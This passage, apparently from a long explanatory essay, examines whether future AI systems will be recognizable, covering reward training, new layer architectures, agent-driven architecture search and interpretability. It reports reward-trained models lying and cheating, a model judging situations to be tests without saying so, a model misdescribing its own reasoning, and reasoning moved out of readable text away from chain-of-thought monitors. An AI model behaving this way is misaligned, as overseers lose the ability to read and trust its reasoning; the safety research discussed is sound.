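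An engineer could recognize every part of the AI that Byrnes describes, and Byrnes agrees that it would still be machine learning. But the engineer's reasons for expecting decent behavior came from systems that imitate people, which are only one kind of machine learning. Other researchers group systems more broadly. Byrnes quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2023 that the basic paradigm had not changed in any way relevant to alignment for over ten years. Those years include MuZero and the first language models, which Byrnes considers wildly different from each other.

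### Byrnes's numbers

To illustrate the 99%, Byrnes imagines asking a model for a difficult proof. He gives these probabilities of a correct answer as guesses, in an example he calls somewhat made up:

| Stage of training | Probability of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After learning to predict text | 0.1% |
| After training on ratings of its answers | 1% |
| After reward for correct solutions | 30% |

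Byrnes counts progress in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the probability. Going from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 0.1% takes about 156 doublings, and going from 0.1% to 30% takes about 8. By his own figures, imitation therefore accounts for 95% of the total, slightly less than the 99% he gives. This share depends heavily on the starting probability, which mostly reflects how long the proof is. If it were 10⁻²⁵, imitation's share would be 90%.

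Measured by success rate, the later stages take the model from one correct proof in a thousand to three in ten, enough to make it useful. That is about eight doublings, and a change of that size could also transform a model's character. If reward training favored a bad habit as strongly as it favors correct proofs here, a habit present in 1% of a model's answers would grow to about 75%. So even if imitation supplies nearly all of a model's competence, it won't necessarily determine how the model behaves.

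### Could a new system imitate people as well?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that a new algorithm would break so completely with language models. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that there is a continuous path from language models to something like MuZero, and that developers would probably take it by using a language model as one component of the new system. He also expects many alignment techniques to carry over. He has pointed out elsewhere that almost any kind of AI can combine imitation with reinforcement learning, and that developers would combine them to get useful results sooner.

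Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which a device in Alice's brain makes her repeat whatever she hears Bob say in the same situation. The device would probably make her a worse thinker. She benefits from predicting what Bob would say, but she needs to be free to disagree with him. Greenblatt replies that nobody has to copy people so crudely, and that what matters is whether developers can get some use out of human data.

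DeepMind's Go programs support each of them in part. The first AlphaGo learned from human games, then improved by playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat one of the world's best players. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned only from self-play and beat that version 100 games to none. Imitation got the developers to a strong program sooner, as Greenblatt would expect, and then they found they could do better without it. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner. Most of what people want from an AI has neither, so developers may need human examples for much longer in those areas.

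An AI that starts with human habits may not keep them. The more it keeps learning from reward, the less of its behavior will come from its original imitation of humans. Greenblatt's mixed system might begin with a language model's decency and lose it later, and he doesn't establish in his reply how fast that would happen.

### Current models already learn from reward

Language models themselves are moving in the direction that worries Byrnes. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, says that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers became a major new stage of training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Models trained this way worked out their own problem-solving strategies.

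This could count against Byrnes in two ways. If much of a model's competence now comes from reward, his 99% is out of date. And if such a model still behaves decently, reward may harm behavior less than he thinks. On the first point, he argues that reward training changes the weights relatively little, because a model may work for a long time before it receives a single reward, while it learns from every token of human text. He cites papers from 2025 that also suggest a small role for reward, though he isn't sure how far to trust the figures in one of them. One commenter on his 2026 essay objected that results that predate the latest growth in reward training may soon lose their relevance.

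He partly concedes the second point. He thinks that language models are generally not scheming at present, but he suspects that reward training makes them more competent and less honest. He mentions users' reports that the first models to get a lot of it lied and cheated more than their predecessors. By fixing faulty training tasks, developers can lose less honesty for the same gain in competence, but he doesn't know whether they can avoid the loss entirely. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* also acknowledges that Claude kept a fairly similar personality through its reward training, but its author doesn't expect that to hold after much more of it.

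In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) restated the argument so that it no longer depends on how far language models can go. If they continue to get their abilities mostly from imitation, he thinks they will never go far beyond human knowledge and some other kind of AI eventually will. If developers instead find a way to take them that far, he thinks it would require so much learning from reward that the protection that imitation provides would wear off. In June 2026 he took back his earlier claim that language models would "plateau". He explained that he had meant a limit like that of chess engines, which keep getting better at chess but aren't going to take over the world.

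Byrnes's critics have the most objections to the second branch. They argue that people went from stone tools to modern science without anyone giving them the answers, so a good enough imitation of people should be able to do the same, and might keep their scruples. Byrnes replies that a language model can imitate a person before or after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not the learning in between. If he is right, long-term progress needs some other process for selecting which new ideas to keep, and he thinks that process has to rely on results in the world. The commenter answered that people also learn from results, and their social instincts keep most of them from becoming ruthless. A model that had learned something like those instincts from human text could perhaps use them in the same way.

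Some researchers are working directly on learning from experience. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, left the programmer John Carmack's company in July 2026 to start his own laboratory. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton wants to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. Sutton and David Silver, one of the researchers behind DiscoRL, have argued together for learning from experience. Byrnes mostly expects people to invent the new kind of AI, but he thinks language models would invent it themselves if they became capable enough.

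## Would a new architecture make an AI unrecognizable?

Byrnes expects the dangerous change to come in how an AI learns. In *AI 2027*, the strangest thing about Agent-5 is its architecture.

An architecture fixes how many layers a network has, what calculation each layer performs, and which information a layer can reach, and training determines the rest. In a transformer, each token can draw on every token before it, but training determines which ones it uses, so a pronoun may draw mostly on the noun it stands for. Researchers have trained transformers on protein sequences and on chess games, and the resulting networks do quite different things. But the architecture still limits what a network can learn. A layer with room for half a million numbers can't store ten million unrelated ones, however long it is trained.

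### How a layer remembers earlier text

The architectures now competing to run language models differ mainly in how they remember earlier text. A transformer uses attention. For each token, the layer computes a query q, which represents what the token is looking for, a key k, which other tokens can match against, and a value v, which is the information it passes on. The output for token t is a weighted average of the values so far:

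output_t = Σ a_i v_i, with a_i = exp(q_t·k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q_t·k_j / √d)

Here d is the length of a key, and both sums run over all tokens up to t. Suppose the keys of two tokens match the query with scores of 2 and 0, and their values are 10 and 20. The weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is about 11.2. To do this for later tokens, the layer has to keep every key and every value.

A recurrent layer instead keeps one memory of fixed size, S, and rewrites it after each token. The simplest kind, linear attention, adds each new pair of key and value to what is already there:

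S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ
output_t = S_t q_t

This goes wrong when a fact changes. If a text gives Ann's locker number as 5 and later as 8, both under the same key, the memory returns 13. DeltaNet, a design from 2021 that researchers have improved several times, first checks what the memory would have returned and then corrects the error:

S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − S_{t−1} k_t) k_tᵀ

With β = 1, the memory moves from 5 to 5 + (8 − 5) = 8.

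State-space layers, of which Mamba is the best known, have a similar form:

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t
output_t = C_t h_t

where x is the input, h is the memory, and A controls how fast old information fades. If A is always 0.9, only about 0.5% of a token's contribution is left after 50 more tokens. Mamba computes A, B and C afresh for each token, so it can learn to hold on to some things and let others go.

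The table compares how much the two approaches store as the sequence gets longer, for a layer that handles 4,096 numbers per token in 32 parallel groups of 128. An attention layer stores 2 × 4,096 numbers for each token. A recurrent layer stores one 128 × 128 grid of numbers per group, regardless of the sequence's length.

| Length of text (tokens) | Numbers stored, attention | Numbers stored, recurrent | Comparisons per group, attention | Updates per group, recurrent |
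|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.2 million | 0.5 million | 0.5 million | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 819 million | 0.5 million | 5 billion | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.2 billion | 0.5 million | 500 billion | 1 million |

One update takes more computation than one comparison, so a recurrent layer saves little on short texts. Many transformers also share keys and values between groups, which makes the store smaller but doesn't stop it from growing.

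The recurrent layer's memory is only as large as what the attention layer stores for 64 tokens, so it has to lose details. Hazy Research's *Efficient language models as arithmetic circuits* (2024) compared how well models with 1.3 billion parameters find information in a document. Mamba did 42% worse than a transformer on documents of length 1,000 and 55% worse at 2,000. The gap widens with length, as one would expect from a memory of fixed size.

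An engineer who knows one of these layers could follow another. *Linear Attention Architectures* describes ordinary attention, DeltaNet and three of DeltaNet's successors in one notation, where they differ in how they fade, erase and write. In 2024 Tri Dao and Albert Gu proved that some state-space layers and some forms of attention are the same computation written in two ways, though their proof leaves out the exponential step that ordinary attention uses.

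### Hybrids, and reasoning without text

Developers now mix attention and recurrent layers because attention recalls details better and recurrent layers need less compute and memory. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* lists several such hybrids. Jamba, from the Israeli company AI21, has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has one for every three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet that can also let its whole memory fade. A model with attention in one layer out of four stores about a quarter as many keys and values as one with attention in every layer.

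Some hybrids begin as ordinary transformers. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites several methods for turning a trained transformer into a hybrid. These methods change the architecture but keep much of what the model has learned. Someone who had studied the original transformer would have a head start in understanding the hybrid.

The number of parts a design changes is a poor measure of how unfamiliar it is. Qwen3-Next replaces three quarters of the attention layers, but it still reads tokens, writes tokens and reasons in text. Agent-3's neuralese would add only one arrow to a diagram of the model, showing activations passed back into it. Researchers at Meta tried this on a small scale in 2024 with Coconut, which is built on the old transformer GPT-2. At chosen points, Coconut passes its activations back instead of picking a token. Within each pass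 it is still a transformer, with the same keys and values. But it writes no text at those points, so an overseer who relied on reading that text would lose more from this one change than from all of Qwen3-Next's new layers.

### How far back is the common ancestor?

Shared ancestry is another way to measure how recognizable a successor would be. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander treats AI as an evolutionary tree and asks which ancestor a future human-level AI would share with today's models. His branching points include neural networks (1950s), networks with several layers (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and written reasoning (2024). Claude and its competitors separated only recently. Alexander thinks a human-level AI will very likely be a neural network, because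 the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too.

This makes "a new paradigm" a much more definite prediction, since the person making it has to say where the new branch begins. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, would keep deep learning but branch off before the language model. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the news site Transformer, describes his alternative, JEPA. While a language model predicts the next word, JEPA compresses what it sees into a more abstract description, discards unneeded detail, and predicts the next description. LeCun wants to combine this with a second part that acts and learns from the consequences. Meta's V-JEPA 2, an early version, learned to control a robot that could move objects it had never seen.

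V-JEPA 2 processes video with a transformer. LeCun is giving up word prediction and much of the plan built around it, but he still uses the layer the 2017 branch is named after. The tree can't show this well because its branches can't join. Hybrids raise the same difficulty, since their recurrent layers come from a line much older than the transformer.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a design that would branch off further back on the tree. He thinks human-level AI will combine deep learning with something else, and has long argued for symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and concepts. The startup Unreasonable Labs is attempting such a combination. Its co-founder Yuan Cao wants to join a language model to a graph of concepts that can keep changing after training. Agent-5, part neural network and part conventional program, would sit somewhere near these designs on the tree.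 The symbolic half of such a system would come from the oldest tradition in AI, whose programs were brittle but reached decisions in a way people could follow.

Large companies are also looking for new architectures. According to Transformer, OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study them, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Alexander doubts that the companies will switch while scaling still works. If it stopped working, he expects them to try proposals they already have. A replacement found that way would be new to most engineers but familiar to whoever had proposed it. An AI designing its successor would not be limited to those proposals, although it would have read about most of them.

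### What would a researcher from 1990 have recognized?

For a rough test of how unfamiliar a later design can look, suppose someone shows a 2026 language model, with full documentation, to a researcher who worked on neural networks in 1990.

| Part of the model | What she would have known in 1990 |
|---|---|
| Layers of adjustable weights | Standard; the perceptron dates from the 1950s |
| Gradient descent with backpropagation | Standard since 1986 |
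| Words as learned lists of numbers | Hinton had trained a small network that did this in 1986 |
| Predicting the next word | Jeffrey Elman published a network that did this in 1990 |
| Learning from reward | Sutton and others had published the basic methods |
| Linear attention's memory | Teuvo Kohonen described a memory of this form in 1972 |
| DeltaNet's correction | An error-correcting rule from 1960 |
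| Sending each token to a few specialist subnetworks | Not yet; the idea appeared in 1991 |
| Attention over all earlier tokens | Unfamiliar in this form |
| Current ways of encoding position and rescaling activations | Unfamiliar |
| Long written reasoning before an answer | Unfamiliar |

She would have placed the model in a known class within minutes. Attention would have taken her longer to understand, but it consists of products, exponentials and a weighted average, and the network still learns by backpropagation. The small modern parts would hardly have mattered. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced several of them with versions from around 2017. The transformer with the older parts needed somewhat more computing power to reach the same quality, but it improved with scale at nearly the same rate.

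The size would have astonished her. NETtalk, a celebrated 1987 network that learned to read English aloud, had about 18,000 weights. DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, has 671 billion, about 36 million times as many. She would have recognized the model but badly misjudged what it could do, because nothing she knew about small networks implied that one this size, trained largely to predict text, could write software.

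The test is also easier in hindsight. The table lists only the ideas from before 1990 that turned out to matter, and she could not have known which those were. The parts of a future architecture may likewise be in print today, among thousands of proposals that lead nowhere.

### What AI agents have found so far

AI agents have been designing neural network architectures since at least 2025. Some searches give the agents more freedom than others, and *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports two that differ in this way. In one, AIRA-Compose, 11 agents had 24 hours to arrange basic building blocks into a network. The agents tested candidates with a few million parameters, and the researchers scaled up the most promising. This produced 14 architectures, some transformers and some mixtures of attention and Mamba. At a billion parameters, the best transformer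 beat Meta's Llama 3.2 design by 2.4% on downstream tasks, and the best mixture beat it by 3.8%.

In AIRA-Design, 20 agents wrote their own attention mechanisms. On two tests with long inputs, their designs came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human results. So agents beat people at arranging parts but fell slightly short at inventing them. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the agents that arranged parts were measured against Llama 3.2, which is one good conventional design, while those that invented parts were measured against the best of many human attempts.

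In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (July 2026), Jeong, Kim and Kim had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a complete network, cut it into as many as 20 slots, and propose up to eight alternatives for each. A conventional evolutionary search then looked for the best combination. The method beat published results on 11 of 17 tasks, none of them language modeling in the usual sense. On one task, classifying images projected onto a sphere, the best earlier error rate was 48.2%. Claude's network reached 45.1%, and the evolutionary search lowered that to 38.7%. Claude found good designs quickly but then stopped improving, and the later gains came from mechanical recombination. Some slots let the search add an operation where a human designer probably wouldn't have put one, so a recombination of standard parts can still look odd.

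Genesys, the system described in *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025), had more freedom in principle. It started from five human designs, including a transformer, Mamba2 and RetNet. Its agents changed one unit of an existing design 75% of the time, merged two designs 20% of the time, and started from scratch 5% of the time. They produced 1,162 designs, and the system trained 1,062 of them, at sizes from 14 million to 350 million parameters. At the largest size, the best of the five finalists averaged 61.81% over nine benchmarks, compared with 61.78% for the transformer. The other four finalists did worse than the transformer. Cheng and colleagues say that their designs beat the human ones on six of the nine benchmarks, but this counts the best of the five finalists on each benchmark separately. All five were variations on known types. The best one, Geogate,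 is a transformer with a modified form of attention.

### ASI-Arch

ASI-Arch is the best-known search and drew the most criticism. It could freely rewrite the code of a DeltaNet layer. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report 1,773 experiments, which took about 20,000 GPU hours including later checks. In the first round, with networks of 20 million parameters, 1,350 candidates beat DeltaNet. The team retested about 150 of these at 340 million parameters and called 105 of them "state-of-the-art". *ASI-Evolve* (2026) gives the same figures but says more plainly that 105 architectures did better than DeltaNet.

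The first version of the paper, from July 2025, was titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. It counted 106 designs, compared them to the famous move 37 that AlphaGo played against a human champion, and called the system the first demonstration of artificial superintelligence for AI research. Skeptics replied that the designs all performed about the same and that the winners had probably been lucky. The current version has a more modest title and abstract.

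The results give the skeptics some support. The team trained five finalists at 1.3 billion parameters, and they beat DeltaNet by 0.07 to 0.97 percentage points, averaged over 14 benchmarks. In the same test, Gated DeltaNet, which people designed as an improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it. Either the new design is worse or the test can be off by about half a point. Any such error would inflate the best of the five finalists' scores. At this size, a different random start or order of training data can move a benchmark score by 2% to 4%, though averaging across benchmarks removes part of that variation. The finalists also needed 42% to 99% more memory than DeltaNet and trained 18% to 32% more slowly.

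There is some evidence on the other side. The system drew general rules from its 105 winners and applied them to three other families of recurrent architecture. All three improved, one by 2.05 points but the other two by only 0.35 and 0.14.

Xu and colleagues had a language model classify where each part of each design came from. Among the 105 winners, 48.6% of the ideas came from human papers, 44.8% came from the system's own earlier experiments, and 6.6% were original, compared with 10.4% among the other designs. A language model's judgment of originality is a rough measure, but it fits the finalists, which use two familiar techniques: sending information along several parallel paths and using gates to control how much each path contributes. The winners rarely used anything exotic, such as mechanisms inspired by physics.

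Developers can ask for novelty directly. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) instructs its agents to base every image network on at least one fundamentally new principle and not to propose minor variations of known models. But a search that keeps the highest-scoring designs will still drop strange ones if they score worse, as most of ASI-Arch's strange designs apparently did.

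### A team of sixteen agents

The most inventive result so far comes from *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (October 2026). Liu, An and colleagues set up 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra as a research team. Each copy had a profile from a different field, such as dynamical systems or Bayesian filtering, and kept its own notes. The team started from Gated DeltaNet-2, a human design from 2026, and had 80 attempts to improve it.

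The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second memory, a single list of numbers that contributes the same background to every query. The two memories predict a value together, and the list updates before the main memory does. If they predict 6 and the right value is 10, the list's update might reduce the error by 2 and leave the other 2 for the main memory.

Four agents contributed to this. One added the list, following a human paper from the same year. A second worked out what the list should represent, and a third, whose field was adaptive filtering, rescaled the corrections. The next version updated the main memory first, which improved text prediction but worsened reasoning and recall. Because of this result, a fourth agent reversed the order. When Liu and colleagues ran the search again without the profiles, it found its best design at attempt 22, and that design scored about half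 as well. They seem to have run each version of the search only once, so some of the difference may be luck.

Nobody had published this exact mechanism, so it is more than a recombination of existing parts. It is still a modest change to a known layer, and an engineer who understands DeltaNet could learn it in an afternoon.

### Why small experiments say little about larger ones

Context-First DeltaNet's results also shifted with model size. In the quick recall test that guided the search, it raised the score from 28.9% to 50.0%. In the full test, it raised the score from 25.8% to 29.8% at the same size, 150 million parameters, and from 66.9% to 67.3% at 1.3 billion. Its common-sense reasoning improved relative to the human design, from 0.3 points behind at the smaller size to 1.9 points ahead at the larger one.

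In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues had already compared ten architectures and found that the best one can change with scale. A small test would also have understated the transformer's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, the recurrent network that it replaced, using models of fewer than 30 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power to reach a modest level of quality and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They estimate that it would have needed about 77 times as much at the scale of large training runs in 2017. If another architecture's advantage grew just as fast, but it was only half as efficient as its rival at the first level of quality, it would be nearly twice as efficient at the second. A search that eliminated candidates based on the first level would already have discarded it.

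The searches also restricted what the agents could find. Liu and colleagues fixed the number and width of the layers, and excluded any design that took more than 1.2 times as long per training step as the original. ASI-Arch automatically rejected any design whose training error was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because an improvement that large usually means the network has access to the words it is supposed to predict. This precaution was sensible, but it would also have discarded a real breakthrough of that size.

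Stronger agents might not have to follow such rules. ASI-Arch's main search used o3 and GPT-4.1, models from the first half of 2025, and even the October team's GPT-6 Astra now has a successor. An AI with a frontier company's computing power could test unusual ideas at full size or conclude that the layer everyone has been improving is the wrong one to work on, but no published search has given an agent that choice.

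## Are today's trained networks already unrecognizable in their details?

An engineer can learn in an afternoon how Context-First DeltaNet updates its two memories after each token, but she still won't know what a trained model would keep in them. She has the same gap in her understanding of every large network, including the transformers she has worked with for years.

The gap exists even though the developers know how the network was trained. They chose the architecture, the training data, the loss and the learning rule, and with enough chips they could run the training again, but they didn't choose the weights. In ordinary software, somebody wrote each line for a reason. If a payroll program deducts 5%, an auditor can ask the programmer why. A weight in a language model might be 0.0173 because moving it there lowered the error, and the training program keeps no record of what the weight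 is for.

Anyone can work out what a network with two weights does by trying a few inputs, but DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights. Reading one per second would take about 21,000 years and leave the reader with a list of unlabelled numbers. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

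### Seeing everything and understanding little

People who use a commercial model through a website can't see its weights, because the company keeps them secret. The company could change that by publishing them, as Alibaba does with many of its Qwen models. Developers can already record every activation, change any of them and run the model again, which is far more than a neuroscientist can do with a brain, but they lack an explanation of the numbers they see. If a law forced companies to publish their weights, outsiders could examine the models as developers do, but they would lack that explanation too.

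The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations in 2009, gave a standard definition of this difficulty. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps she would need to know to justify the result. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. So opacity, like recognition, depends on the person and the time.

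Taken strictly, the definition covers too much. No person could check all of the tens of billions of multiplications that a large language model performs for each token, but no person could check every step of a weather forecast either, and meteorologists understand forecasting programs quite well. Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) separates three things a person might know about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that the whole system follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in one run, with a particular input on a particular machine.

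| Transparency | Weather forecast | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Meteorologists know the equations and how the program solves them | Developers know how the network learned, but mostly not the methods it learned |
| Structural | Programmers can match parts of the code to parts of the method | Engineers can do this for the code they wrote, but not for most of the weights |
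| Run | Engineers can record the inputs, the steps and any faults in the machine | Engineers can record every activation, mostly without being able to interpret it |

A language model is hard to place in the table because it contains two algorithms. Engineers wrote the first, which multiplies grids of numbers in a fixed order and takes up a few hundred lines of code. Training produced the second, which is whatever method those multiplications carry out, such as a way of adding numbers or of guessing which person a pronoun stands for. When people say that nobody understands these systems, they mean the second algorithm.

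### A network that learned to add

Researchers have occasionally recovered such an algorithm in full. The best-known case is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 paper by Neel Nanda and colleagues about a single-layer transformer with a little over 200,000 weights. It had learned to add two numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorized these first, and much later in training it fairly suddenly began to get the other pairs right too. Nanda and colleagues had the architecture, the data, the learning rule and every weight, but they still had to work out how the network added.

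The clue was that many of the numbers inside the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input went from 0 to 112. The network had turned each input into an angle and stored the cosine and sine of that angle. For an input a, the angle is wa, with w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which the network could do with an identity from school trigonometry:

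cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Take k = 1, so that each step around the clock is about 3.19°. The number 100 sits at 318.6°, with cosine 0.750 and sine −0.662. The number 20 sits at 63.7°, with cosine 0.443 and sine 0.897. The identity gives

0.750 × 0.443 + 0.662 × 0.897 ≈ 0.925

which is the cosine of 22.3°, the position of 7.

The network also has to choose among 113 possible answers. It scores each answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With k = 1, the wrong answer 8 would score 0.998, too close to 1 to be safe. The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If it weighted them equally, the correct answer, 7, would score 5 in total and 8 would score about −2.0. Nanda and colleagues checked the explanation by deleting waves from the network's activations, and found that the network needed only the five they had identified.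 They also found that the method had been forming gradually for thousands of steps before the test scores jumped, so someone who watched only the answers would have misjudged what was happening.

Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that a similar network could use a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, they trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Those with ordinary attention tended to multiply cosines and sines, as Nanda's network did. Those whose attention could only take a plain average of the inputs instead placed both numbers on the circle and found the point halfway between them. For 100 and 20 on the 113-hour clock, this is the point (0.596, 0.118), which lies in the direction of 11.15°. Doubling that gives 22.3° again. This method struggles when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because the midpoint is then close to the center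 and its direction is hard to detect. Using several values of k makes up for this, since two numbers that are opposite for one value usually aren't for another.

Both kinds of network gave the right answers, so nobody could have told them apart by giving them sums. Specialists still disagree about whether the two add in the same way. In late 2025, Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded from the geometry of the activations that both designs implement the same algorithm. If networks this small are still in dispute, a full account of a large one is likely to be hard to produce. DeepSeek-V3 has about three million times as many weights as Nanda's network, and most of what it does has no exact formula to look for.

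Researchers have since traced pieces of much larger models. In 2025 Anthropic's interpretability team studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the team asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Presumably it had learned that explanation from human text, largely separately from the method it had developed in training.

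### How much can researchers explain now?

Two of the largest interpretability teams have stopped trying to explain whole networks this way. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on safety problems and measure its progress there. Nanda, who had decoded the adding network, no longer expected to do the same for a frontier model. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and the team increasingly has to investigate real misbehavior by its models, which often means finding out what a model was "thinking"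 when it acted.

Translating activations into text has turned out to be more tractable. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy receives a list of activations h and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the list:

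h → description → ĥ

Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. Suppose the model has inferred from a conversation that the user is a nurse. A description that leaves this out makes h harder to rebuild, so the first copy learns to include it. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method showed that the model sometimes judged a situation to be a test without mentioning this in the text it wrote.

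The training does not reward the description for being true, or even readable. The two copies could in principle end up with wording that works for them but misleads people, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings by other methods. Another tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how small changes in a layer's activations affect the model's later output, and uses the average effect to turn the activations into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, made it more reliable by sorting activations into clusters and mostly ignoring the clusters that gave poor results. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

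These tools can show that a model suspects it is being tested, without showing how that suspicion arose. In Creel's terms, they give some run transparency but very little functional transparency.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argues that the field gave up too early because it misunderstood neurons, the individual units in a network's layers. Researchers had found many neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. They concluded that a network with more concepts than neurons combines unrelated concepts more or less arbitrarily, which they called superposition. They therefore trained a second network to separate the concepts, and studied its output instead of the original neurons. In one early case, the second network split a layer of 512 neurons into more than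 4,000 features.

Cammarata re-examined InceptionV1, the old image network behind some of the most famous examples. Its neuron for cats and cars turned out to respond to a V shape that both have, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the same size and data. He also saw neurons branch out from one meaning to neighboring ones during training. One first detected "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", in which "i" and "y" are never adjacent. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think this combination of meanings was arbitrary.

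His figures for language models are much better than earlier ones:

| Model | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A small model with one layer | 2023 | The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability |
| A model in OpenAI's automated study | 2023 | About 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, on the most generous measure |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | About 90% had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained |

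The rows use different measures, so the jump from 1.7% to 90% comes partly from a change in what counts as interpretable. The last row also counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns that the numbers depend on the threshold for ignoring weak activations and on what someone counts as one job.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea more strictly on another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's error in predicting text by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron studied. Using only the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire, but the comparison was with random text, and it's easy to tell a passage about Colorado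 from a random one. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with guesses based on the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair at best. Some neurons, however, had several unrelated meanings.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells interpretability and, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed an acquisition or partnership with it. But some support comes from work at Anthropic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also found neurons easier to interpret than earlier work had assumed. Neurons chosen for their apparent meaning detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.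 The neurons also helped an auditor find behavior that someone had deliberately trained into a model and hidden.

Critics doubt that this amounts to understanding. Before the companion paper came out, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings.

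Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they count different things. In Nanda's adding network, an observer could have given every neuron a label like "fires in a wave that repeats every eight numbers" and predicted its activations well, without realizing that the network was adding angles. Small gaps in the labels also add up. If 3% of neurons are unexplained and the gaps fall at random, a process that runs through 50 neurons has about a 22% chance of avoiding them all (0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22). If Cammarata's evidence holds up, researchers would have a good list of parts and a reason to try again to work out how they fit together.

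### Models write down less of their reasoning

Until recently, developers could partly make up for not understanding a model's weights by reading what the model wrote while it worked. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and others, recommended monitoring this text but warned that the opportunity might be fragile. In early 2026, OpenAI still found models' reasoning generally easy to monitor. It also tested whether models could control the content of their reasoning when told to, and none scored above 15.4%.

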